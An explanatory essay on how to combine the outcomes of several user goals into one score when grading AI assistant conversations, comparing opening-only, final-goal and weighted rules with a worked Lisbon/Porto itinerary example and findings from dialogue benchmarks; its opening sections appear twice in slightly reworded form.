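# Combining the outcomes of several goals into one score for a conversation

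## What is scored when a conversation has several goals

Conversation scoring means grading a whole exchange between a person and an AI assistant with a single number. When the person wants only one thing, the grader judges whether they got it. But many conversations have several goals. For example, a user might ask for a travel plan, then for help with an email, then return to the travel plan with a different destination. A goal is something the user wants from the conversation, whether stated or inferred, that a grader can judge separately as met or unmet. Its outcome is how far the assistant met it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). A scoring rule is the formula that combines the outcomes of all the goals into one number. There are several sensible rules, and which of two assistants scores higher can depend on the rule used.

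People who build assistants want a single score, mostly to make decisions, even though a plain list of outcomes would hold more information. A company that tests a new version on half its customers, for example, has to choose which version to keep. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), of Amazon's Alexa team, explain in *Joint Goal Segmentation and Goal Success Prediction on Multi-Domain Conversations* that monthly user counts change too slowly to show the effect of changing one function, while hand-labelled complaints are sensitive but arrive too late for a running experiment. Others want a score to follow a product over time. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked AIDA, an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave, expenses and IT, by its Goal Success Rate, the share of user goals it fulfilled. The rate rose from 63% to 79% in six months.

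In *UserRL* (2025), Qian, Liu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated users. Their method, GRPO, samples several conversations on the same task and rates each against the group's average, so each conversation must have a single score. To compute it, they tried adding up the rewards from all turns, and also discounting later rewards so that early progress counted for more. For models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the way they scored the whole conversation mattered more than the way they divided credit among its turns. A scoring rule used in training therefore affects how the assistant learns to behave, as well as its results in a comparison.

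Before applying any rule for combining outcomes, the grader needs a list of the goals, an outcome for each, and a record of how each goal ended, because no such rule works directly on the raw transcript.

### The Lisbon conversation

An invented example shows these three things. An office worker plans to meet a friend in Lisbon over a long weekend and asks an assistant for an itinerary, which is goal 1. It should fill all three days, fit her flight times, stay within her budget, keep each day's stops within walking distance and include vegetarian dinners. Each requirement is worth 0.2. Goal 2 is an email asking her manager for the Friday off. It should name the right Friday (worth 0.4), strike a tone that suits the manager (0.3), say who will cover her work (0.2) and be short (0.1). Then the friend writes that the meeting has moved to Porto, so she asks for a Porto itinerary instead, with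 the same five requirements. This is goal 3, which replaces goal 1 and is the last goal in the conversation.

Suppose she has this conversation with three different assistants. The friend's message arrives at the same point each time and doesn't depend on how well the assistant has done so far.

Assistant A writes a Lisbon itinerary that meets all five requirements. Its email is short and names the right Friday, but the tone is stiff and it doesn't mention cover, so the outcome is 0.5. When she asks for a Porto itinerary, A sends the Lisbon one again under a new heading, so the outcome is 0.

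Assistant B answers the opening request with a page of Lisbon's history and no plan. The user moves on to the email without pursuing it, and B gets only the Friday right. But B's Porto itinerary is exactly what she wanted.

Assistant C is passable throughout. Its Lisbon plan doesn't account for her flight times and leaves out the vegetarian dinners, so it meets three of the five requirements. Its email gives the Friday and says who will cover, but it is long and far too informal. The Porto plan has the same two gaps as the Lisbon plan.

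| Goal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lisbon itinerary (opening) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2. Email asking for Friday off | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3. Porto itinerary (final) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

### Finding the goals in a transcript

Unlike the goals in the example, real users' requests are not numbered, so someone has to decide where one goal ends and the next begins.

Wang and colleagues treat the choice of what to score as a labelling task. They use the goal as a unit between the single turn (one user message and the reply) and the whole dialogue. In their example, a user says "Play Jackson" and gets a song called "Jackson" by Johnny Cash and June Carter. The user then asks for Michael Jackson, and the right music starts. Next, the user asks the assistant to turn on a lamp. The assistant asks whether the user means the table lamp, and the user answers "No, never mind". The human annotation counts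 the music as a success and the lamp as a failure, a difference that would make a single verdict on the whole dialogue ambiguous.

The team trained a language model to identify such goals automatically by labelling each turn as the start of a goal or the continuation of one. The model uses the two turns before and the two after, and the time between them. A second output classifies each goal as a success, a failure or unactionable. The training set held about 500,000 dialogues, each labelled by one annotator, and 44% of them had only one turn. Of the goals, 75% were successes, 14% were unactionable and 11% were failures.

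Wang and colleagues tested the model on about 30,000 further dialogues, each labelled by three annotators, and took the majority label as correct. They compared the model with a single human annotator. In dialogues of more than one turn, the model found the correct boundaries 4.4 percentage points less often than the human did, but got boundary and verdict right together 2.7 points more often. That supports their conclusion that the model is about as good as one person, but they publish only the differences, so we don't know how good one person is. The model was also weaker on failures, the rarest label. This matters when comparing two fairly good assistants, because they are likely to differ in their failures.

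Labels of this sort treat a goal as an unbroken run of turns. Piskala and colleagues make the same assumption for AIDA and list it among their limitations, since users do return to earlier topics. Web search gives some idea of how often. In *Beyond the Session Timeout*, Jones and Klinkner (2008) had annotators go through three days of queries from each of 312 Yahoo users. The annotators found 2,922 goals, 16% of which users had revisited or mixed with others. The data are web searches from 2007 rather than chats with an assistant, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

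It can be hard to tell whether a changed request is a new goal or a revision of the old one. The music example has one goal, because the user wanted Michael Jackson all along and only corrected the assistant's misunderstanding. The change from Lisbon to Porto is harder to classify. Under the scheme in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), it would count as a revision, because a user who first wants a restaurant in New York and then one in Brooklyn keeps the same task and changes a detail. Jones and Klinkner told their annotators to put two queries under one goal if they shared the same criteria for success. By that guideline there are two goals, because no Lisbon plan could satisfy someone who is going to Porto. The two itineraries would still belong to one larger "mission", Jones and Klinkner's term for a set of related needs.

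The two itineraries can reasonably be counted as separate goals or as one revised goal, and the choice changes the score. With three goals, assistant A's outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their simple average is 0.5. If the itineraries are one goal, judged by what the user finally wanted, the outcomes are 0 and 0.5, and the average drops to 0.25 for the same work. The Lisbon conversation keeps three goals because a grader can judge each itinerary separately. The simple labelling scheme would also require three, because the email comes between the two itineraries and the request for Porto therefore cannot continue the turn before it.

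More careful annotators would not solve the problem. In *When F1 Fails*, Coen (2025) studies the related task of dividing dialogues into topics and argues that no single level of detail is correct. Across eight datasets, changing how readily a system marked a topic boundary affected the score more than switching systems did. Coen also cites an earlier annotation study in which people agreed poorly overall but much better on the most prominent breaks. The practical lesson is to fix the level of detail before comparing assistants and to use the same list of goals for all of them.

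## What is scored when a conversation has several goals

Conversation scoring means grading a whole exchange between a person and an AI assistant with a single number. When the person wants only one thing, the grader judges whether she got it. In many conversations, though, the user wants several things. She might ask for a travel plan, then for help with an email, then for a change to the plan's destination. A goal is something the user wants from the conversation, whether stated or inferred, that a grader can judge separately as met or unmet. The outcome of a goal is how far the assistant met it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). A scoring rule is the formula that combines the outcomes of all the goals into one number. There are several sensible rules, and the choice between them can change which of two assistants scores higher.

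A list of outcomes holds more information than a single number, but people who build assistants still want the number, mostly because they have decisions to make. For example, a company that gives half its customers a new version and half the old one has to choose which to keep. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), working on Amazon's Alexa, explain in *Joint Goal Segmentation and Goal Success Prediction on Multi-Domain Conversations* that monthly user counts move too slowly to show the effect of changing one function, while hand-labelled complaints are sensitive but do not suit a running experiment. Others want to follow a product over time. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked the share of user goals fulfilled by AIDA, an assistant that answers employees' questions about leave, expenses and IT. This share, which they call the Goal Success Rate, rose from 63% to 79%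 in six months.

When an assistant is trained on conversation scores, the scoring rule affects what the assistant learns, as well as how it compares with others. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated users. Their method, GRPO, samples several conversations on the same task and rates each against the group's average, so each conversation must have a single score. They tried adding up the rewards from all turns, and also discounting later rewards so that early progress counted for more. For models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, how they scored the whole conversation mattered more than how they divided credit among its turns.

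The grader first needs a list of the goals, an outcome for each, and a record of how each goal ended, because no rule for combining outcomes can work directly from the raw transcript.

### The Lisbon conversation

Suppose an office worker plans to meet a friend in Lisbon over a long weekend and asks an assistant for an itinerary. This is goal 1, and it has five requirements worth 0.2 each: the itinerary should fill all three days, fit her flight times, stay within her budget, keep each day's stops within walking distance and include vegetarian dinners. She then asks for an email to her manager requesting the Friday off, which is goal 2. The email should name the right Friday (worth 0.4), strike a tone that suits the manager (0.3), say who will cover her work (0.2) and be short (0.1). Then the friend writes that they should meet in Porto instead, so she asks for a Porto itinerary with the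 same five requirements. This is goal 3, which replaces goal 1 and is the last goal in the conversation.

Suppose she has this conversation with three different assistants. The friend's message arrives at the same point each time and does not depend on how well the assistant has done so far.

Assistant A writes a Lisbon itinerary that meets all five requirements. Its email is short and names the right Friday, but is stiff in tone and doesn't mention cover, so the outcome is 0.5. When she asks for a Porto itinerary, A sends the Lisbon plan again under a new heading. The outcome is 0 because the plan is useless for Porto.

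Assistant B answers the opening request with a page of Lisbon's history and no plan. She moves on to the email, where B gets only the Friday right. But the Porto itinerary is exactly what she wanted.

Assistant C is passable throughout. Its Lisbon plan doesn't account for her flight times or the vegetarian dinners, so it meets three of the five requirements. Its email specifies the Friday and who will cover, but it is long and far too chummy. The Porto plan has the same two gaps.

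| Goal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lisbon itinerary (opening) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2. Email asking for Friday off | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3. Porto itinerary (final) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

### Finding the goals in a transcript

Real users do not number their requests, and someone has to decide where one goal stops and the next begins.

Wang and colleagues treat this as a labelling task. They use the goal as a unit between the single turn (one user message and the reply) and the whole dialogue. In their example, a user says "Play Jackson" and gets a song called "Jackson" by Johnny Cash and June Carter. The user then asks for Michael Jackson, and the right music starts. Next, the user asks the assistant to turn on a lamp. The assistant asks whether the user means the table lamp, and the user answers "No, never mind". The music goal succeeded and the lamp goal failed, so a single rating of the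 whole dialogue would be ambiguous.

To recover such goals automatically, the team trained a language model to label each turn as either beginning a goal or lying inside one. Its input includes the two turns before and the two after, and the time between them. A second output classifies each goal as a success, a failure or unactionable. Each of the roughly 500,000 dialogues in the training data was labelled by one annotator, and 44% of the dialogues had only one turn. Of the goals in the training data, 75% were successes, 14% were unactionable and 11% were failures.

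Three annotators labelled each of about 30,000 dialogues, and the majority label became the standard against which the team measured the model and a single human annotator. In dialogues of more than one turn, the model found the correct boundaries 4.4 percentage points less often than the human did, but it got both boundary and verdict right 2.7 points more often. That supports the team's conclusion that the model is about as good as one person. However, they publish only the differences, so the human's own accuracy is unknown. The model was also somewhat weaker than the human on failures, the rarest label. This matters when comparing two fairly good assistants, because they are likely to differ in their failures.

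Labels of this sort treat a goal as an unbroken run of turns. Piskala and colleagues make the same assumption for AIDA and list it among their limitations, since users do return to earlier topics. Web search data gives some idea of how often. For *Beyond the Session Timeout*, Jones and Klinkner (2008) had annotators go through three days of queries from each of 312 Yahoo users. The annotators found 2,922 goals, 16% of which users had revisited or mixed with other goals. This figure is at best a rough guide to chats with an assistant, since it comes from 2007 search logs.

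It is harder to tell whether a changed request is a new goal or a revision of the old one. The music example is easy because the user presumably wanted Michael Jackson all along and was only correcting a misunderstanding. The change from Lisbon to Porto is harder to classify. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, would call it a revision, because in their scheme a user who first wants a restaurant in New York and then one in Brooklyn keeps the same task and changes a detail. Jones and Klinkner told their annotators to put queries under one goal if they shared criteria for success. By that guideline, Lisbon and Porto are two goals, because no Lisbon plan could satisfy someone who is going to Porto. The two itineraries would still belong to one larger "mission", Jones and Klinkner's term for a related set of needs.

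Both readings are defensible, and the choice moves the score. Take assistant A and a simple average. With three goals its outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average is 0.5. If the two itineraries are one revised goal, and the grader judges it by what the user finally wanted, the outcomes are 0 and 0.5 and the average drops to 0.25. A's work is the same in both cases. The Lisbon conversation keeps three goals, because a grader can judge each itinerary separately. (The two-label scheme would force the same answer. The email stands between the itineraries, so the request for Porto cannot continue the turn before it.)

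More careful annotation would not solve the problem. In *When F1 Fails*, Coen (2025) studies the related task of dividing dialogues into topics and argues that no single level of detail is correct. Across eight datasets, changing how readily a system marked a boundary affected its score more than switching methods did. Coen also cites an earlier study in which annotators agreed poorly overall but much better on the most prominent breaks. It would help to fix the level of detail before comparing assistants and use the same level for all of them.

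Judgments of outcomes are no more reliable than judgments of the boundaries between goals. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, asked two people whether chatbot users had completed their main task by the end of a conversation. The two agreed in 62% of the sampled cases, with a kappa of 0.25 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement). The sample overrepresented unusual cases, so agreement may well be higher on ordinary conversations. Part of the difficulty was that some conversations had no goal to judge. In WildChat, a public collection of chat logs, many of the conversations that a model had marked incomplete were ones where the user had no concrete task and had, for instance, only said "Hi". The outcome of 0.6 in the Lisbon conversation looks exact because the example came with a checklist, which most users never supply.

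### How a goal ends

The outcome records what the assistant achieved. The grader also needs to know which of five things the user did with the goal.

- Met: the user still wants the goal at the end, and its outcome is 1.
- Left open: she still wants it, and its outcome is below 1. The email ends this way with all three assistants.
- Replaced: she exchanged it for another goal, as she did with the Lisbon itinerary.
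- Withdrawn: she dropped it for reasons unrelated to the assistant's work. If her office announced that it would close that Friday, she would have no more use for the email.
- Given up: she dropped it because the assistant was failing at it.

Replaced, withdrawn and given-up goals are abandoned goals. The rest are still-wanted goals, including those the assistant has already met. A goal's ending is separate from its outcome. The grader judges an abandoned goal by how things stood when the user dropped it, so A's Lisbon itinerary has an outcome of 1 even though it ends as replaced.

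A similar list appears earlier in the theory of rational agents. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define a committed agent as one who keeps a goal until she believes she has achieved it, believes she never will, or no longer has her original reason for it. These conditions correspond roughly to met, given up and withdrawn. A footnote adds that an agent might also drop a goal that conflicts with one of higher priority, which comes close to replacement. Replaced goals have long been part of test data too. According to *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (2019), a user's goal in MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of task dialogues, may include both what the user wanted at first and something different that she wants in the end. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, modelled changing intent as a set of goals in which the user adds, deletes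 and replaces items.

Few existing schemes record as much as the five endings do. *Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2011) gives a goal three final states: satisfied, failed and terminated. A goal that an agent drops for any reason becomes "terminated", so withdrawn goals are not separated from given-up ones. Any rule that blames the assistant only for given-up goals needs that distinction. The annotation format in *Multi-party Goal Tracking with LLMs* (2023) does at least separate answering a goal from closing it. For example, the annotator marks a visitor's goal as answered when somebody tells the visitor where the toilets are, and as closed when the visitor says thank you.

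Visitors say thank you more reliably than chat users do. Levesque and colleagues describe two drivers, one following the other until he knows his own way home. If the follower pulls over, the leader cannot tell whether he has recognised the road or his car has broken down. In their theory, real partners must therefore tell each other the status of their goal. A chat user has no such obligation to an assistant and may close the window without explanation. Even an explicit "never mind", as with the lamp, could mean that the user has lost patience or has just reached the switch.

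### From outcomes to one number

Most of the rules in use or under discussion are versions of one formula. Number the goals from 1 to n, write o for an outcome and w for the weight a goal receives, and the score is

S = (w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + wₙoₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

No weight is negative, and at least one is above zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights turns them into shares of the total score, so weights of 1, 1, 1 and weights of 5, 5, 5 give the same result.

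A rule in this family is a way of choosing weights. In the Lisbon conversation, weights of 1, 0, 0 score only the opening request, and weights of 0, 0, 1 score only the final goal. Weights of 1, 1, 1 count all goals equally. To score only the goals the user still wants, the grader uses 0, 1, 1. She needs the record of endings for this, because the outcomes don't show that the user stopped wanting Lisbon. Weights can also reflect each goal's importance, or increase towards the end of the conversation.

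The whole family shares two properties. First, S always lies between the worst outcome and the best. Assistant C, whose outcomes are all 0.6, therefore scores 0.6 whatever the weights, so the choice of weights can change only the scores of A and B. Second, good work on one goal can make up for bad work on another, and the weights determine how much is needed. If the email weighs twice as much as an itinerary, a gain of 0.2 on the itinerary makes up for a loss of 0.1 on the email.

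Some rules don't allow that kind of trade, so the formula can't express them. The all-pass rule counts a conversation as a success only if every goal in it was met. The minimum rule takes the worst outcome as the score. No weights reproduce either rule. In a conversation with two goals, both rules give 0 whether the outcomes are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. For the formula to do the same, each goal would need a share of zero, but the shares have to add up to one.

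The plain sum adds the goal scores without dividing by the number of goals. When every assistant has the same list of goals, the sum ranks the assistants in the same order as the equal average. When the lists differ in length, longer lists tend to get higher scores. For example, five half-met goals add up to 2.5, while one fully met goal gives 1. Qian and colleagues summed rewards over turns in this way, with each reward representing a further step towards completing the task.

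Penalty rules subtract from the score for each goal the user gave up on. If the user gave up on every goal and every outcome is 0, the weighted formula gives 0 whatever the weights, but a penalty makes the score negative.

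## Scoring only the opening request

The simplest weighting gives the first goal the whole score. The grader judges how fully the assistant met the first request and ignores everything the user asked for afterwards.

The best argument for the rule is that assistants influence what users ask for next. A user who sees a draft thinks of changes to it, and one who gets a poor answer may settle for something smaller. A grader who counts later goals may therefore be giving different assistants different tests. The opening request is the only goal in a conversation that the assistant certainly didn't influence.

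In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) looked for such influence in 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. They split each goal into small requirements and had a language model trace which earlier messages had prompted each one. Once users had set out their initial requirements, the requirements they added under the assistant's influence steadily increased. In 60% of a small sample that the team sorted by hand, the assistant produced something and the user then thought of an addition or a change. The tracing relies on a model's reading of transcripts, so it cannot show what the same users would have asked of a different assistant.

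This influence can raise an assistant's score without helping the user. In simulated collaborations, Kim and colleagues found that the final work met 75.1% of the requirements that assistants introduced, compared with 62.7% of those that users introduced. Most of the gap came from requirements that an assistant proposed and carried out in the same turn. Without those, the assistants' figure was 61.5%. The influence can also come from an agent's mistake. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out in *τ-bench*, a test of customer service agents, that a user might cancel or exchange something because the agent quoted the wrong price. A grader who counts the cancellation as a new goal then rewards the agent for completing a request that its own error caused.

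*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the statistical version of the argument. Analysts measuring a treatment's effect should not compare groups selected by something the treatment may have changed. If a treatment keeps more weak patients alive than the control does, its survivors will be frailer on average, and a comparison among survivors will make it look worse than it is. Similarly, a good first answer may encourage users to make harder requests, which would lower the assistant's average score on later goals.

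In simulation, a tester can also send every assistant the same opening request. In a live test with random assignment, opening requests are alike only on average, and they may start to differ as returning users learn what their version does well.

### Goals fixed before the conversation

A tester who knows the goal beforehand can write it down and check it before any assistant sees it. Tests of task-oriented dialogue, in which a system books tables or changes flights, have long relied on goals written in advance. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected about 10,000 conversations for *MultiWOZ*, in which one crowd worker played a tourist and another a clerk. The tourist followed a goal that the researchers had already generated, such as booking a four-star hotel with free wifi in the centre for three people, then a table at a moderately priced restaurant in the same area.

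Later work grades systems against these goals. Kaiser, Ernst and Szarvas (2024), in *Learning from Relevant Subgoals in Successful Dialogs using Iterative Training*, count a dialogue as successful if the last place the system offered fits the goal's constraints and the system gave every detail the goal called for, such as an address. *SpeakRL* (2025) has a similar rule, with G for the user's goal:

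Success = 1 if the assistant has met all constraints in G by the end of the conversation, and 0 otherwise

This is the all-pass rule, applied to the requirements of a goal that the tester has fixed in advance. On the Lisbon itinerary, A would score 1 and B would score 0. C would also score 0 because it met only three of the five requirements.

Fixing users' goals in advance makes it easier to compare versions of an assistant. *MAC* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions on simulated users with predefined MultiWOZ goals. Average success rose from 53.7% to 58.4% when the assistant could ask clarifying questions. Because the goals were the same for every version, the gain cannot have come from steering users towards easier requests.

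In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that only one final state of the company's database could be correct. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her the most money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if the return is the only change it makes to the database and its messages contain both amounts. To find faulty instructions, the team ran every retail task at least 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. They later read 40 failures by GPT-4o and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they fixed.

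The simulated customers in *T1-Bench* (2026) still pursue predefined goals. A manual review of all 580 tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) found 101 that needed correction.

Some written targets are still wrong. In one task from τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an agent gave the right answer, $708, but failed because the written target, $1,628, included flights the customer had asked to cancel. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on some τ²-bench tasks, an agent that does nothing gets the same verdict as one that does the task correctly. Still, anyone who finds such a mistake can fix it for every assistant with one correction, which is much harder when a grader infers the goals separately from each transcript.

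### The first message is not the whole goal

In all of these tests, the tester fixes the goal in advance rather than taking it from the customer's first message, and the customer may reveal it over many turns. For example, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulates conversations by splitting a complete instruction into pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, and the rest add details. Tack and colleagues distinguish such late details from revisions, like the move from New York to Brooklyn. A user who asks for a restaurant and later mentions being vegan has revealed more of the same goal.

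Real first messages often leave a lot out. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) counted the distinct content words in conversations with at least five user messages. The first message contained a median of 24.5% of the user's distinct content words in a commercial collection and 18.2% in PRISM, a public one. A small share would be expected from one message out of five or more, and some of the later words may belong to new goals or respond to the assistant. Tannenbaum also searched for nine kinds of content, including budgets, locations and corrections. Among conversations that contained any of these, 15.7% in the commercial collection and 12.2% in PRISM had the full set in the first message.

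Reading the opening request too literally can therefore change the scores. If the office worker had mentioned her flight times and the vegetarian dinners only in a follow-up message, C's Lisbon plan would meet all three requirements in the first message. Grading on that message alone would then give C a score of 1, the same as A. It is better to grade the goal behind the opening request, including details the user supplies later. Putting every detail in the first message would also avoid the problem, but *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) points out that this may remove part of the assistant's work, such as asking for a missing constraint.

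A tester can fix the goals in advance and still score what the user asks for later, as long as the script includes the change of plan. In some MultiWOZ goals, the tourist has a request that nothing in the database can satisfy, along with an alternative. For instance, if no restaurant served Australasian food, the tourist was to ask for British.

### The verdict on the Lisbon conversation

If the Lisbon itinerary gets all the weight, A scores 1, C 0.6 and B 0. B's zero on that goal is fair, but the office worker is going to Porto, and only B gave her a complete plan for that trip. Because the score doesn't count her change of mind, A ranks first even though it sent the Lisbon plan again and left her the worst prepared.

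The result can be worse if the grader checks only the final state, as in τ-bench. Suppose the assistants also book her hotel, and the tester based the target state on her opening request. The grader would then fail an assistant that moves the booking to Porto, as she later asked, and pass one that ignores the change. Using this score as a training reward would teach assistants to stick to the opening request even after users change their minds.

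The argument from influence doesn't justify this verdict. The friend's message has nothing to do with the assistant's work, so the assistant influenced the Porto goal no more than the Lisbon one. A tester could write the change into the script and keep the advantages of a fixed goal. But with real transcripts, the grader often can't tell whether a user changed plans because of a friend or because the first answer was disappointing.

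An opening-only grader ignores a change of mind, much as researchers in medical trials sometimes disregard what happens after treatment begins. Defenders might cite this similarity, but a change of mind alters what the person wants, and the events ignored in a trial often don't. In a pain trial, for example, some patients take extra painkillers. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* describes a "treatment policy" strategy, corresponding to intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers ignore the extra medication and use the pain scores as they are. A patient who takes an extra pill still wants less pain, whereas the office worker has no use for a Lisbon plan. Even in medicine, intention-to-treat analysis doesn't address some important questions, according to *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*.

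The rule also misses differences between assistants. Tack and colleagues gave models 100 database-query problems, once as complete single messages and once as conversations in which the user revealed details, revised them and switched tasks. GPT 5.2 solved 77% of the single-message problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%. In the conversations, GPT 5.2 fell to 61% and Gemini only to 72%. Some of the drop may come from details arriving late, not only from users changing their minds. But the single-message scores would not have predicted the 11-point gap between the models in conversation.

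### Narrower uses of the rule

One reply is to use the rule only where goals rarely change. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that two-turn exchanges, apparently one message and one reply, make up over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. If the message contains a single goal, the opening-only rule gives the right score, but so does every other version of the weighted formula, because a single goal gets all the weight however the grader assigns weights.

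The choice of rule matters in longer conversations, where the condition often fails. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Opening requests made up 27% of the messages and new requests 40%, or about three for every two openings. The new requests include substantial rewordings of the original request, so the 40% overstates the number of new goals. Even so, scoring only the opening request would probably leave out much of what these users wanted.

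Goals can shift even in customer service, where the rule seems safer. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) has 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel built around shifting goals, but its designers wrote the shifts, so the benchmark doesn't show how common they are. The rule can also fail when goals are stable. The office worker would have wanted the email even if the friend had never written, and the rule would still have given it no weight.

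The tester also has to choose the setting before seeing the conversations. Keeping only the transcripts in which the user's goal stayed the same would select on something the assistant may have affected. Users who changed goals after a bad answer would drop out of the sample, making the assistant that gave the answer look better. The first reply therefore limits the rule to services with a narrow, predictable purpose and describes it as unsuitable for general conversation.

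Another option is to report a separate score for the opening request alongside the score for the whole conversation. This takes little extra work and keeps one measurement that the assistant's influence on later requests cannot distort. If a new version raises the overall score but not the opening score, the tester has a reason to check whether it is steering users towards easier requests. In the Lisbon conversation, the opening score would also record that B's first answer was useless, which a good final result might otherwise hide.

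But then the opening request no longer settles the comparison by itself. Suppose a company is choosing between A and B, and its other figure is the outcome of the final goal. A scores 1 and B scores 0 on the opening request, and the scores are reversed on the final goal. To choose between them, the company still has to decide how much weight to give each figure.

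## Scoring only what the user wants at the end

Scoring only the opening request put A first, although the office worker is no longer going to Lisbon. The opposite rule scores only what the user wants when the conversation ends. Work on the old goal is worth little to someone who has changed their mind, so crediting A for its Lisbon itinerary overstates how much A helped her.

One version of the rule gives all the weight to the last goal the user raised. In the Lisbon conversation this is the Porto itinerary, so B scores 1, C 0.6 and A 0. The other version scores every goal the user still wants at the end. The office worker still needs the Friday off, so the email counts alongside the Porto plan. With equal weights, B scores 0.7, C 0.6 and A 0.25.

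Software requirements show why the two versions need separating. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks up passwords and other secrets. The program must raise an error if a required secret is missing, but it may return a default value if an optional one is. A user might state these rules in separate messages. The last message would then contain only one rule, but the program would still have to follow both.

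Assistants can also be better at carrying out a user's newest request than at preserving earlier wishes that still apply, or the reverse. *Trip+*, a travel-planning benchmark by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), measures the two separately. Of the 18 models tested, Gemma-4-31B did best on new requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on preserving earlier ones.

The still-wanted version also depends less on how graders count goals. Treating the two itineraries as one revised goal lowered A's simple average from 0.5 to 0.25. Under the still-wanted version, A scores 0.25 either way, because the Lisbon plan gets no weight whether it is a replaced goal or an early form of a revised one. Two graders can disagree about whether Porto is a new goal and still give the same score, provided they agree that she no longer wants Lisbon.

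They also have to agree on how to combine the remaining goals. B scores higher than C only if the email gets less than two thirds of the weight. If an assistant has to meet every goal the user still wants, all three fail, because none wrote a complete email.

### How benchmarks build the final target

Several benchmarks from 2026 test how assistants handle changing requests, and they grade the result against what the user wants at the end. Their designers usually build the conversation around a problem that already has a reliable grader, so that they know exactly what the user's final goal is.

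Zhang and colleagues did this for IntentFlux with tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases. They split each task into small items, and a simulated user adds, deletes and replaces items as the conversation goes on. For example, the user might ask for one programming language and later switch to another, or impose a constraint and then withdraw it. Applying the edits in order gives the final set, and the original grader checks the assistant's answer against it. The team included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. They call the items goals, but most are requirements of a single task, like the budget or the vegetarian dinners in the Lisbon itinerary, and the grader judges the task as a whole.

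Tack and colleagues put a complete problem at the last turn and invented a history leading up to it. That history can include late details, revisions, and what they call a function switch, in which the user moves from one task to a related one, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table. Since every conversation ends at the original problem, the original grader still works.

InterruptBench, from *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), interrupts agents partway through 165 tasks on websites. The interruption adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or retracts a detail. Together, the first request and the interruption mean the same as the original task, and an agent succeeds only if it does what the user wants after the last update. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 68 of the 165 tasks when it received a correction, and only 7 when it did not, so an agent that keeps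 following the uncorrected request gets almost no credit. The difference was smaller for retractions, presumably because work that respects an unnecessary constraint can still be right.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares changes that the user accepts with changes that the user rejects. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks. In one, a user is buying four bags and considers buying two instead. If she accepts the change, the correct total falls from $300 to $150. If she rejects it, the total stays at $300. The target is therefore whatever is still in effect, which may not be the last option the user mentioned. Similarly, if the office worker had considered Porto and then decided to stay with Lisbon, A's original plan would have been right.

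### Failures that the rule exposes

Grading against the final target catches a kind of failure that single-message tests miss. In IntentFlux, the average score was 0.778 when one message contained the whole task and 0.469 when the user changed the task during the conversation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a control with the same number of turns but no changes. The score was 0.734, so length explains only a small part of the drop.

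The changes may also affect which model looks best. Of the eight models in IntentFlux, Qwen3.6 Plus had the highest share of fully correct answers on single messages, 64%. In the hardest conversations, its share fell to 19.2%, the second lowest, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest, 26.4%. The gap between these two is only nine of the 125 test tasks, so the models' order in the hardest conversations is uncertain. The drop from single messages to the hardest conversations is much larger than this gap, and it occurred for all eight models.

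Tack and colleagues found a similar problem on school maths questions, where GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six changes, two of which only revealed further details.

Intent-Eval gives a better idea of how much the change of mind itself matters. The baseline is a conversation in which the user reveals the task over several turns and never proposes a change. Averaged over eight models, accuracy was 5.55 points below this baseline when the user accepted a proposed change and 8.06 points below it when the user rejected one. A neutral exchange of the same length, in which the user only asked for clarification, lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so the proposal added a loss of about 1.1 points after an acceptance and 3.6 after a rejection.

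The rejected cases are especially informative because the correct answer never changed. When a model solved a task in the baseline conversation and failed it after a rejection, its answer contained the rejected content in about 60% of cases. In those cases, the model used something the user no longer wanted, which is roughly the mistake A made when it sent the Lisbon plan under a new heading.

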